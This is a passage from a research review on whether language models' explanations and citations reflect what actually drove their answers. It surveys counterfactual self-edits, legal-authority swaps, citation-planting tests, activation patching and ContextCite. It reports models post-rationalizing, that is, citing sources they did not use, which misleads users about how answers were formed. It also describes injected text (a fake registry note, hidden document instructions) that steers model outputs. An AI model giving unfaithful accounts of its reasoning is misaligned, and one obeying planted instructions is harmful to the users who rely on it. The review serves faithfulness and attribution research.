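excess distance = d(original, model's edit) − d(original, nearest edit that changes the answer)

Suppose a house has 2,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and one floor, and the smallest edit that would change the model's answer is to increase the area to 3,500 square feet. That edit has a size of 0.04. If the model instead proposes 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, its edit has a size of 0.75, and the excess distance is 0.75 − 0.04 = 0.71.

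Mayne and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with two requests. One asked for any revision that would change the answer. The other explained the distance measure and asked for the smallest such revision. The results below are averages over the seven models, and the excess distances cover only valid edits.

| Task | Any edit: valid | Any edit: excess distance | Smallest edit: valid | Smallest edit: excess distance |
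|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House price | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When models were free to make any edit, they often made extreme ones. Asked to revise a house's details so that it would be worth more than $1.5 million, o3 returned the largest house available in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest edit that would change the answer, models usually changed too little to alter it. No model found the smallest edit in more than 32% of cases on any task.

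The researchers looked for simpler explanations of the failures. When they reworded the question to check whether the models' answers were unstable, 91.4% of Llama's invalid edits on the income task stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings. Trouble working out the distances may have held back some models, but o3 picked the closest of four houses every time in a separate test and still failed to write reliable small edits.

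Mayne and colleagues also read 30 samples of a DeepSeek-R1 model's written reasoning on the house task. The reasoning compared distances correctly but never considered how the model itself would judge the revised house, and often treated the decision as though it belonged to some other model. Instructing the model to predict its own answer for at least five candidate edits raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. They suggest that ordinary training gives models no incentive to learn to predict their own behaviour in a separate session.

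To highlight well, a model only has to identify which parts of the input mattered, but for these edits it also has to judge how much to change them. If a model adds 500 square feet when its answer would change only after 1,500, the edit fails even though it changed a feature that mattered. The invalid small edits therefore show that models misjudge how far a feature has to move, but the models may still know which features count. The large edits don't settle whether they do, because an edit that changes every feature, like a highlight that covers the whole document, doesn't show which ones mattered.

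### Larger models change their own answers more often

A more recent study, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), found more favourable results. It tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged film reviews and decided whether one text followed from another, then made minimal edits intended to flip their answers and judged the edited text afresh. With the basic prompt, the smallest Llama model flipped its own answer on 3% of the reviews and the largest on 82%. For Qwen, the rate rose from 17% to 94%.

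Across all the models, tasks and prompts, the rank correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87, where 1 would mean that a larger model always had a higher rate. The researchers also calculated what share of each model's changes fell inside passages that people had marked as evidence for the correct label. This share tended to rise with model size, with a rank correlation of 0.78, but it was only about 50% to 59% for the largest models.

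Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own predictions. But as with the deletion tests, larger models may just be better at guessing what would sway any reader. Testing whether a model's edits work better on itself than on another model would help distinguish these explanations, but the study didn't do this. Because both correlations are with model size, they also don't show whether the edits that flipped an answer were the ones that matched the human evidence.

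Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success, which seems to conflict with these results, but the two studies measured the size of an edit differently. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close the edited text was to the original, whereas Mayne and colleagues measured how far the edit went beyond the smallest one that would have worked. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes only one word of a review, but it may make the review much more positive than it needs to be to change the model's answer. The first measure would count this as a small edit even if "watchable" would have been enough.

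The tasks also differ. A model can make a review positive with plainly positive words, even if it can't predict the point at which its own answer would change. On the house task, a small edit succeeds only if the model can predict that point to within a few hundred square feet. When Mayne and colleagues let models edit freely, the edits changed the models' answers nearly every time, much as the larger models' edits did on film reviews.

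The apparent effect of model size also depends on the range of models tested. The smallest model in Mayne and colleagues' study had 27 billion parameters, while much of the improvement that Kalyvas and colleagues found was among models smaller than that. Between the Qwen models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, the flip rate rose from 92% to 94% on reviews and fell from 95% to 94% on the other task. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that their smaller models tended to produce valid edits more often, but in their main results the larger model of a family did better in 12 of 18 comparisons. Together, the studies suggest that very small models are bad at changing their own answers and that larger ones can usually do it with a blunt edit. Larger models have not been shown to be better at finding the point at which an answer changes, which is a separate skill.

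One of Kalyvas and colleagues' prompts tests highlights more directly by having the model list the words that caused its answer and then change only words on that list. The largest Llama and Qwen models still flipped 89% and 83% of their answers on reviews, so the listed words usually included enough to reverse the verdict. The edits also stayed closer to the original and matched the human evidence better in most settings. Kalyvas and colleagues report that this prompt lowered flip rates, but in their figures the rates were higher than with the basic prompt in 11 of 20 settings and lower in 9. The three largest Qwen models flipped fewer answers on both tasks, although their edits matched the human evidence better.

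Whether or not a model can accurately explain its own answers, a user can check an edit it wrote by running the model on the edited input and seeing whether the answer changes. Randl and colleagues found that many of these edits were invalid, but that sampling several and checking each one largely solved the problem. An edit that passes shows how the model behaves on one other input, but it may not be the smallest edit that changes the answer, or involve the words that mattered most in the original.

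### Swapping the legal authority

Researchers can also choose the edit themselves, by changing something the model has named as the basis for its answer. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) did this with legal questions. They told seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters to reason in writing, name the legal authority they relied on and give a verdict. They then replaced that authority with another and checked whether the verdict changed. Most comparisons used 30 cases per model.

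"Authority" meant something different in each of the four datasets. In three of them, the document stayed the same and only the question changed. For cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the model read the facts and decided whether there had been a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, and then whether there had been a violation of Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. For US Supreme Court opinions, the question changed from whether the case concerned criminal procedure to whether it concerned economic activity. For non-disclosure agreements, it changed from one contractual obligation to another. In the fourth dataset, CaseHOLD, the model chose which of five legal holdings fit an excerpt from a US court decision. Here the researchers edited the excerpt, replacing the name of the cited precedent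 with "Doe v. Roe".

Models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of their responses, but their verdicts changed much less consistently:

| Material | What changed | Verdicts that changed | Verdicts that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases and US Supreme Court opinions | The article or subject in the question | 30.0–76.7% | 23.3–70.0% |
| Non-disclosure agreements | The obligation in the question | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–56.7% |
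| CaseHOLD | The precedent's name in the excerpt | 0.0–21.7% | 78.3–100% |

An unchanged verdict is often correct. The facts of a case may show no violation of either Article 8 or Article 3, so a careful judge would answer no both times. Sadhu and colleagues therefore repeated the test on cases where the correct answers differed. Verdicts changed in 21.4% to 53.3% of the human rights cases, 33.3% to 66.7% of the Supreme Court cases and 50.0% to 66.7% of the agreements, though the figures for agreements rest on 10 to 12 documents per model. A model that gives the same verdict twice in such a case has got one of them wrong. It may have ignored the authority, or it may have considered it and misjudged the facts. The test doesn't distinguish between these, so a model that is bad at law would also score low.

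The researchers also checked whether any change to the prompt would have the same effect. On the human rights cases, rewording the question without changing its meaning altered 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts. Swapping the article altered more for every model tested. But a made-up authority altered 10.0% to 51.7%, and for both Qwen models it altered more verdicts than the real Article 3 did. Sadhu and colleagues accept that their design does not fully separate the effect of the authority from the effect of altering the question.

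CaseHOLD avoids that problem because the question and the five options stay the same, but the excerpt may contain enough to identify the right holding without the precedent's name. A lawyer who read the excerpt with the name replaced by "Doe v. Roe" might well choose the same option. The unchanged answers show that the name was mostly unnecessary, so a cited case name isn't proof that the decision depended on it, but the model may still have used the legal content around the name. A test closer to the lease example would keep the question and rewrite the rule in the document so that a different verdict followed.

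In a further experiment, the researchers did add text that should determine the verdict, though it was not a legitimate reason for one. To the facts of the human rights cases, they added a fake registry note that told the model to find a violation. Five models gave that verdict 73.3% to 96.4% of the time. They would have found a violation in many cases anyway, so a better estimate of the note's influence is how often the verdict differed from the model's original one, which was only 18.5% to 41.4% of cases.

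Sadhu and colleagues also describe FACET, a 2026 test by Venkateshwar Reddy Jambula that edits the facts of US tort cases, which concern liability for harm. It checks whether a model's account of the factors behind its decision changes along with the facts. They report that the account changed for moderately standard legal factors but not for the most standard ones, possibly because models mention textbook factors whatever the facts of the case. If so, a highlight on the most obvious legal factor would be weaker evidence of influence than a highlight on a less expected one.

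## Whether models use the passages they cite

A citation to a retrieved passage can also be weak evidence that the passage influenced the answer, because a model may cite whichever passage looks like the obvious source. Researchers have tested this by altering the passages and checking whether the model then cites a different one, and by examining the model's internal computation.

### Why checking the source is not enough

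In the full version of the Berlin example from Wallat and colleagues, the model has one document stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany and another stating that Berlin has the best night-life. A model that post-rationalizes settles on its answer first and then attaches a citation that fits. It may cite either document, because both contain the word "Berlin".

Checking whether the passage supports the claim catches only the night-life citation. Even a perfect check can't show whether the model read the fact in the passage or remembered it, because it compares only the claim and the passage, which are the same in both cases.

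Wallat and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that a faithful citation should meet when the input changes. One is that adding irrelevant material should not change the citation as long as the answer stays the same. This led to a planting test, which has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from several retrieved passages and cites a passage for each statement.
2. The experimenter copies a few words from one statement and adds them to a passage that the model did not cite for it.
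3. The model answers the question again, using the altered passages.
4. The experimenter checks whether the model now cites the altered passage for that statement.

The passage the model first cited is still there and still supports the statement. The altered passage has gained a few matching words but usually no real evidence. A model that chooses citations by meaning should therefore rarely switch to the altered passage, unlike one that matches words.

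Wallat and colleagues published the first version in December 2024. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG, on Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. They planted very short text, often just a name such as "Emperor penguin", in a document. The model cited that document in 12% of cases when it was chosen at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. They concluded that post-rationalization is probably common, but acknowledged that their test assumes the planted text does not change how the model produces its answer.

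### Four words about Heath Ledger

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller open model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They used about 500 questions from each of four datasets. Natural Questions, QAMPARI and HAGRID draw on Wikipedia, and RAGTruth draws on other web pages. The model received five passages per question and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation, or reply that it didn't know. They then planted the longest four-word sequence from a sentence, measured in characters.

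One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered that Heath Ledger does and cited passage 1, from an article about Ledger, which says he played the Joker in Christopher Nolan's 2008 film. Passage 4 was a plot summary of the Batman cartoon episode "Christmas with the Joker" and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4.

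Because the second answer may use different wording, Khan and Bhuyan looked for the sentence that shared the most words with the original one and checked only that sentence's citation. They also kept cases in which the planted words did not reappear. Wallat and colleagues had used the reappearance of the statement to confirm that the citation was for the same claim, but Khan and Bhuyan found that the model repeated itself, so the four words came back in 60% to 74% of answers even when nothing had been planted.

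### A control with nothing planted

A model might have cited the altered passage anyway. To allow for this, Khan and Bhuyan also ran the test without the planted words and subtracted one rate from the other:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted)

In their main version, Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited. Removing the words restores the original prompt, and since the model always picked the most probable token, it would give its original answer and citation. The control rate is therefore zero by design. The attributable rates were 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. They summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven, although the rate on QAMPARI was closer to one in eleven.

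The control makes a large difference when the altered passage is one that the answer already cited for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan selected these passages because the original answer cited them, so without planting the citation rate was 100%. Planting the words lowered the rate at which the model cited the passage anywhere in its new answer to between 79% and 90%, so these high rates are not evidence of post-rationalization. When they counted only citations for the sentence whose words they had planted, the rate attributable to planting was 10.6% to 19.7%, and only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

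This doesn't necessarily explain the 55% that Wallat and colleagues reported for the same kind of passage, because they describe counting only citations for the planted statement, not citations anywhere in the answer. Other differences could explain their higher rates. Command R+ can cite several documents for one statement, so it can add the altered document without dropping the original. In Khan and Bhuyan's format, which allows one citation per sentence, the altered passage has to replace the original. The models and the planted words also differed.

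Khan and Bhuyan's control compares passages containing planted words with unedited passages, so it can't separate the effect of matching words from the effect of adding any four words. Adding four unrelated words would have tested this. Another of their experiments suggests that the problem is small. They replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question, which is a much bigger change, and without planted words the models cited the new passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases (0.2%). With planted words, the attributable rate for Qwen2.5 was 2.1% to 10.8%.

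### Rewarding correct answers

Developers now train some models to search for information by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts many questions, a program compares each final answer with a reference answer, and training makes the behaviour that led to correct answers more likely. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such search agents, all trained from the same Qwen2.5 model, to see whether this also improves their citations. These are the attributable rates when the words were planted in an uncited passage:

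| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Only one of the twelve differences from the base model was statistically significant. R-Search's rate on RAGTruth was 3.0 points higher, which is worse (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). Khan and Bhuyan find the lack of improvement unsurprising, because a model that attaches the wrong citation to a correct answer still receives the full reward. They suggest adding the planting test to the reward.

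The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that this rules out a large improvement, but 7 points is half the base model's rate on Natural Questions and more than its entire rate on RAGTruth. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the confidence interval runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse. So training could have removed a quarter of the moved citations on that dataset without the study detecting it.

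The agents had also been trained to search in several rounds, but in this test they received five fixed passages and could not look for more. Search-R1 replied that it didn't know on 52% of QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so the two models' rates come from different sets of questions. Giving every model the same passages makes the comparison of citations cleaner, but the study doesn't show whether an agent cites more faithfully when it has found the evidence itself. It also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of any further training on search data, because it has no model trained on the same data by other means.

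### What a moved citation proves

The Ledger case doesn't quite establish that a model's citations fail to show where its answers come from, though Khan and Bhuyan treat it as a sign of this. They conclude from the case that a tiny addition can get a model to credit a passage that played no part in its answer. Suppose the model originally read the actor's name in passage 1, wrote its sentence, and then cited the passage that best matched the sentence's words. Passage 1 would have been the best match, and the citation would have been faithful, since that passage did influence the answer. When the exact words "Heath Ledger plays the" were added to the cartoon summary, it became the better match. The citation could have moved in the same way if the model had instead known the answer from memory.

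The moved citation is therefore good evidence about how the model chooses citations, but weak evidence about where the original answer came from. Matching words will often find the true source, because an answer taken from a passage tends to share its wording. This method becomes unreliable when another passage uses similar words, which is common when a search returns several pages on one topic.

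Khan and Bhuyan also give a more charitable reading of a moved citation. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain the planted words from its answer, so citing that passage could count as following instructions. This reading is weak for "Heath Ledger plays the", which is not a complete statement. It would be stronger if the four words gave a person's birthplace and were added to a passage about that person, because the passage would then support the claim. Khan and Bhuyan have not checked by hand how often this happens. They always put the words at the end of the passage, so a tendency to notice the ends of passages could have affected the rates.

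A citation that doesn't move doesn't prove that the model used the passage, either. The model could answer from memory and then choose a supporting passage by its meaning, and a few stray words elsewhere would not change that choice. The planting rate could therefore be higher or lower than the share of citations that misrepresent where the answer came from.

### Changing the fact instead

An experimenter can test whether an answer depends on the passages by changing a fact in them, as in the counterfactual edits to the lease. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did this for dates and other numbers that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced the number with a false one everywhere in the passages and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original.

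In one case, the edited passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but the model still gave 1977 and cited three of the passages. Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of classifiable claims came from memory. In the four models larger than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of these claims had a citation, about the same as for claims taken from the passages. A citation therefore did not indicate that the model had used the source.

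The rates depend heavily on how the passages are edited. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 4.6% of claims came from memory when the researchers moved dates by two to five years, 8.2% when they moved them by 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Abbas and colleagues point out that rejecting an impossible date may simply be good judgement. An earlier version of their test left the original numbers in passage titles, such as "2016 Summer Olympics", so some answers that seemed to come from memory could have come from the titles. Fixing this cut the same model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

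In the same study, models often followed a passage even when they knew the answer. The 7-billion-parameter model could produce 220 of the original values without any passages, but it followed the edited passages for 191 of them. Prior knowledge therefore makes post-rationalization possible but not usual. The test can't show what happens when a passage agrees with the model's memory, because the model may handle agreement differently from contradiction.

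Abbas and colleagues also used automatic support checkers to try to identify the claims that models had made from memory, and the checkers did no better than chance. The researchers attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with their answers. But after the edit, no cited passage contained the number that the model had given from memory, so a good checker should have detected the mismatch. The result is therefore stronger evidence that those checkers were weak than that checking support has limits. In the Berlin example, even a good checker would find no mismatch, because the passage does support the answer.

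### Swapping parts of the computation

Wallat and colleagues thought that confirming their interpretation would require examining the model's internal states. One of them, Maria Heuss, took this approach with Ian van Dort in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, using a method called activation patching. As a model processes a text, each layer computes a set of numbers, called activations, at every token. The experimenter runs the model on two similar inputs that lead to different outputs, and copies some of the activations from the first run into the second. If the second run's output shifts towards the first's, the copied activations carry information that matters for the difference between the outputs.

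Van Dort and Heuss studied Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. They asked it short factual questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and gave it one document each time. In one run, the document stated the answer, as in "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." In the other, the document was a sentence of the same form about something irrelevant. They told the model to cite the document if it used it, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

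After the answer, the model could either write an opening bracket, which begins a citation, or a full stop, which ends the sentence. Van Dort and Heuss took the difference D between the model's raw scores for these two tokens and calculated how much of the gap between the runs a patch closed:

score = (D with patch − D with irrelevant document) / (D with relevant document − D with irrelevant document)

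In a hypothetical example, D is 4 in a run with the relevant document and −2 in a run with the irrelevant one. If copying some activations from the first run into the second raises D to 1, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch restored half of the tendency to cite.

The patches suggested that the process begins by matching names. In the first layer, the model adds information to its representation of "Uganda" in the document, and attention then carries this information to "Uganda" in the question. Although the question has the same wording in both runs, changing the activations at that word in the question was enough to restore or disrupt the citation. This suggests that these activations record whether the document mentions the same country.

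Many components in later layers then contribute to the decision to cite. Disrupting a single attention head, one of the parallel units that carry information between tokens, could remove more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but restoring any one head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model cites only when several conditions hold at once, so one failure can prevent a citation even though no single component can produce one.

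Van Dort and Heuss had expected the activations at the answer, "Kampala" in this example, to be central. If the model cites a document because it took the answer from there, the representation of the answer should help determine the citation. Signals did come together at the end of the answer in later layers, but the answer's representation was not among the most decisive influences. They suggest that the model may decide whether to cite through a separate process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

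This is suggestive, but they did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap. The design also favours name matching, because only the relevant document was about the subject of the question. Comparing the two documents was therefore likely to show where the model registers this difference. A harder test would have used a document that mentioned Uganda without naming its capital. If the model cited that document too, name matching alone would be a convincing explanation.

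### Turning citations up and down

Van Dort and Heuss also tested whether adjusting the components they had found could correct citation mistakes. Multiplying the output of the components that favour citation by 1.2 restored more than 90% of the missing citations to relevant documents, with almost no effect on the answers. Multiplying the output of the components needed for citation by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents, with a small loss of accuracy.

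These experiments confirm that the components affect citation, but on the full set of questions, increasing their output produced somewhat more citations of irrelevant documents as well as more correct citations. Reducing it lowered both. The best overall result came from multiplying their output by only 1.1. If the components had tracked whether the model used the document, strengthening them should have added correct citations without adding irrelevant ones.

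The same adjustment had a small effect on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. A response counted as correctly cited only if it cited every necessary document and no others. The share of correctly cited responses rose from 0.1% to 2.4% across 6,808 questions. With slightly stronger amplification, the number of responses with both a correct answer and correct citations rose from 4 to 124. Some responses did not count because they used "from Document 1" instead of the required format, but the method was still far from solving the problem.

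### What the model retains about its source

Another experiment on models' internals is more encouraging about what models could report. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters a question and a one-sentence document, then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. As a model reads and writes, it stores vectors for each token, which it can use through attention when processing later tokens. The researchers altered these vectors after the model had answered but before they asked about the source.

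Removing or replacing the document's vectors at that point never changed the model's report. The researchers then took two runs in which the model gave the same answer, such as "Paris", once with a document stating that Paris is the capital of France and once with a sentence about snow. When they copied the question and answer vectors from one run into the other, the report always changed to match the run the vectors came from. The models were therefore using information stored while they answered, not rereading the document to check whether it fitted the answer.

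The reports may still be inaccurate. The researchers kept only runs in which the model had initially given the expected report, and they acknowledge that the traces may record that a relevant document was available, not that the model used it. The information at "Uganda" in van Dort and Heuss's experiment could be such a trace. A model that kept only this record would report the document as its source whenever the document matched the question, even if it had answered from memory.

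### Internal signs of unsupported citations

Internal measurements may also help to find bad citations. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, had Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters write long reports from up to 15 documents. A larger Llama model judged whether each cited document supported the claim, and agreed reasonably well with human assessors on a sample. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to predict these verdicts from four measurements taken as the model wrote the citation number:

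- how closely the model's internal state matched the source text it was attending to
- how much attention went to the very first token of the input, which models seem to use when combining information
- how strongly the feed-forward layers, which researchers associate with stored knowledge, changed the internal state
- how far the changes made by attention and by the feed-forward layers pointed in the same direction

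For the 8-billion-parameter model, the best classifier had an AUC of 0.737. This is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen bad citation as more suspect than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would give 0.5. The classifier caught 69% of the bad citations, but only a third of the citations it flagged were bad. It might help a reviewer decide what to check first, but it would be a poor automatic warning for readers.

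The classifiers are meant to detect citations that don't support the claim, which is a different fault from post-rationalization. If a model answers "Berlin" from memory and cites a document containing that answer, Dassen and colleagues count the citation as correct. They found stronger feed-forward activity with correct citations than with bad ones, which contradicts the idea that bad citations come mainly from relying too much on memory. They think the model's knowledge helps it confirm what it reads. But the same pattern could appear if models often cited correctly because they already knew the fact and then found a document that matched. Their measure of similarity to the source text doesn't show which explanation is right, because for the larger model it was higher for correct citations with one type of classifier, lower with another, and not clearly different with a third.

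### Frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answering short factual questions from passages chosen in advance. Results may differ for legal and medical questions, because the answer is less likely to be a single name or date that the model can recall and match. Even among factual questions, the planting rate on RAGTruth, where answers are longer, was a fifth to a third of the rates on the Wikipedia datasets.

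No one appears to have published a planting test on a current frontier model. The test could be run on one, since the experimenter only needs to change the passages and read the new answer. Activation patching is harder because it requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

Results from smaller models don't clearly indicate what to expect from frontier models. In experiments by Abbas and colleagues, the share of claims from memory generally rose with size among the Qwen models, from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a higher rate than any of them, so size isn't the only influence. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave the altered number but added a warning that the source seemed wrong, which the other models rarely did. For instance, when the passages dated the last season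 of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, it repeated the date and added that this could be an error. A frontier model might similarly detect a sentence fragment about Heath Ledger at the end of a cartoon summary.

*CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) is the closest experiment on a more capable model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The model searched the web to answer everyday questions, and the researchers saved everything it found. They picked 113 pairs of pages that supported the same fact, changed the order or layout of the pages, and had the model write its final answer again. When a page had headings and lists instead of continuous prose, the model cited it an average of 0.50 more times per answer, and it cited the competing page almost as often as before. The results were inconclusive on whether the layout changed how likely the model was to cite the page at all.

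Layout can therefore affect which sources receive credit, even when the facts stay the same. But both pages supported the fact, so either citation was correct, and the new layout may have changed which page the model used. Selvam and Ghosh therefore say they measured visible credit, not reliance. When they reran GPT-5.4 on identical input, it changed its decision about whether to cite a given page 15% of the time. A planting test on such a model would need repeated runs with and without the planted words, because the control rate would no longer be zero by design.

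Other studies of frontier models measure whether citations support the claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that even for the strongest of the 14 models it compared, only 39% to 77% of citations were factually accurate. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a "citation faithfulness" score of 0.417, which it interpreted as low reliance on the cited text. The score comes from RAGAs, a toolkit that uses a language model to judge whether sources support an answer. It can reveal unsupported claims, but even a high score would not show that GPT-5.5 had used the passages it cited.

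## Highlights computed from deletions and attention

A program can look for influential text without asking the model for an explanation. It can delete parts of the document and record how the probability of the answer changes, or it can read the attention weights that the model computed while writing the answer. These highlights don't depend on the model's judgment of what makes a good reason. But both methods can also miss influential text, and deletion requires many runs of the model, while reading attention weights requires access to its internals.

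### Random deletions and a simple formula

Deleting one sentence at a time takes one run per sentence and overlooks sentences that repeat each other. ContextCite, a method Cohen-Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, deletes random sets of sentences instead. It makes a shortened copy of the document, keeping each sentence with probability one half, and records how probable the original answer is when the model reads that copy. It repeats this with other random copies, then fits a formula that predicts the probability from which sentences were kept.

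Let vᵢ be 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing, and let p(v) be the probability of the original answer. The formula is:

log(p(v) / (1 − p(v))) ≈ b + Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

The left side is the log-odds of the answer. A sum can predict log-odds more naturally than a probability because log-odds aren't limited to values between 0 and 1. The weight wᵢ is how much sentence i raises the log-odds, and ContextCite uses it as the sentence's score. The constant b reflects what the model can guess or remember without the document.

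To illustrate, suppose the document about George Harrison has three sentences. The first gives his birth date, the second gives the release date of the album, and the third names the studio. The model answered "25", and the shortened copies give these invented results:

| Sentences present | Probability of "25" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.95 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.73 | 1 |
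| 3 only | 0.12 | −2 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.95 | 3 |

The weights w₁ = 3, w₂ = 2 and w₃ = 0, with b = −2, fit every row. The birth date scores highest, the release date second, and the studio zero.

A real document has far more sentences, and the program would normally need at least as many runs as there are weights to find. ContextCite needs fewer because most sentences have almost no effect on any given statement. It fits the weights with LASSO, a standard technique that minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty of λ × Σᵢ|wᵢ|, where λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful sentences to exactly zero. If only k of d sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly in proportion to k × log d, so doubling a document from 100 to 200 sentences adds only about 15% more runs if k stays the same.

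Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that 32 runs were enough, including for one document with 98 sentences. They estimate that these runs take 32 times as much computation as producing the original answer. The runs can be done in parallel, and the same runs can be used for every statement in the answer.

### Do the scores predict anything?

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that combine several documents, and summaries of news stories. They used two small models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. In one test, they removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the statement fell. In another, they deleted new random sets of sentences and checked whether the summed scores of the remaining sentences ranked the resulting probabilities correctly.

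With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative, including deleting one sentence at a time, average attention, and gradients. Gradients measure how sensitive the answer's probability is to tiny changes in each token's internal representation. More runs improved ContextCite further. It did less well when the units were single words, perhaps because a statement depends on many words and the words depend on each other.

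These tests define influence as the effect of deleting text, so they favour a method fitted to deletions. A more independent test uses text with a known effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents. One article about the Transformers comics, for example, contained an instruction to begin the answer with a particular phrase. When the model followed a hidden instruction, ContextCite scored that instruction highest more than 95% of the time.

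One apparent miss involved an article about Tupper Lake, New York, in which the researchers had planted a string of characters to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise it. Phi-3-mini refused, but ContextCite gave the highest score to an ordinary sentence in the article, about a war protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused when the researchers left the string out, so ContextCite had identified the real cause, and the researchers were wrong to assume it was the string.

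The scores can also help check facts. Llama 3 was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when given only the highest-scoring sentences than when given the whole document. If the text that influenced an answer doesn't support it, the answer may well be wrong.

### Where deletion scores mislead

Suppose a document says that a man was born in 1990, and the model writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite would probably trace the first sentence to the document but find no source for the second. It measures the probability of each statement given the answer so far, and the model can work out the age from its own previous sentence. A program could reveal the document's indirect influence on the age by treating the answer's earlier sentences as possible sources too.

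Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John. Deleting it might therefore make an answer about Charlie's travels less likely both because Charlie's home is missing and because the trips now seem to be John's. The score combines the two effects.

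As in any deletion test, a sentence that plainly supports the answer can get a low score if the model had already learned the fact in training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that users may find this unintuitive.

Trinh and colleagues try to separate the document's contribution from the model's prior knowledge. For some attribution methods, they credit a passage with shaping the answer if its share of the total score is at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages. They attribute the rest to prior knowledge. But the shares add up to 1, so they can't all be below 1/k. Whenever any passage has a positive score, this rule credits at least one passage, even if the model answered entirely from memory.

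Repeated information is also a problem for the formula, because the effect of deleting one copy depends on whether another remains. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes this as a structural failure of methods that score each passage by its marginal effect. Random deletions still work when there are two copies, since a quarter of the shortened documents lack both. With six copies, only one shortened document in 64 lacks them all, and there is a 60% chance that none of 32 runs will include such a document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside a few runs to check whether the fitted formula predicts their results. This would catch many bad fits, but not those caused by repeated text that the random deletions never remove completely.

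*Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) returns to deleting one sentence at a time. Its method, ARC-JSD, compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens with and without a sentence, and adds up the differences over the answer. On a set of questions that combine several documents, ARC-JSD picked out the sentence that the dataset marks as evidence about 10.7% more accurately on average than the other methods tested, including ContextCite. This test measures whether a sentence supports the answer, not whether it influenced the model. ARC-JSD also needs a run for every sentence, or about 94 for an average document in that set. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs a program needs to estimate all the single-sentence effects at once.

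### The dispute over attention

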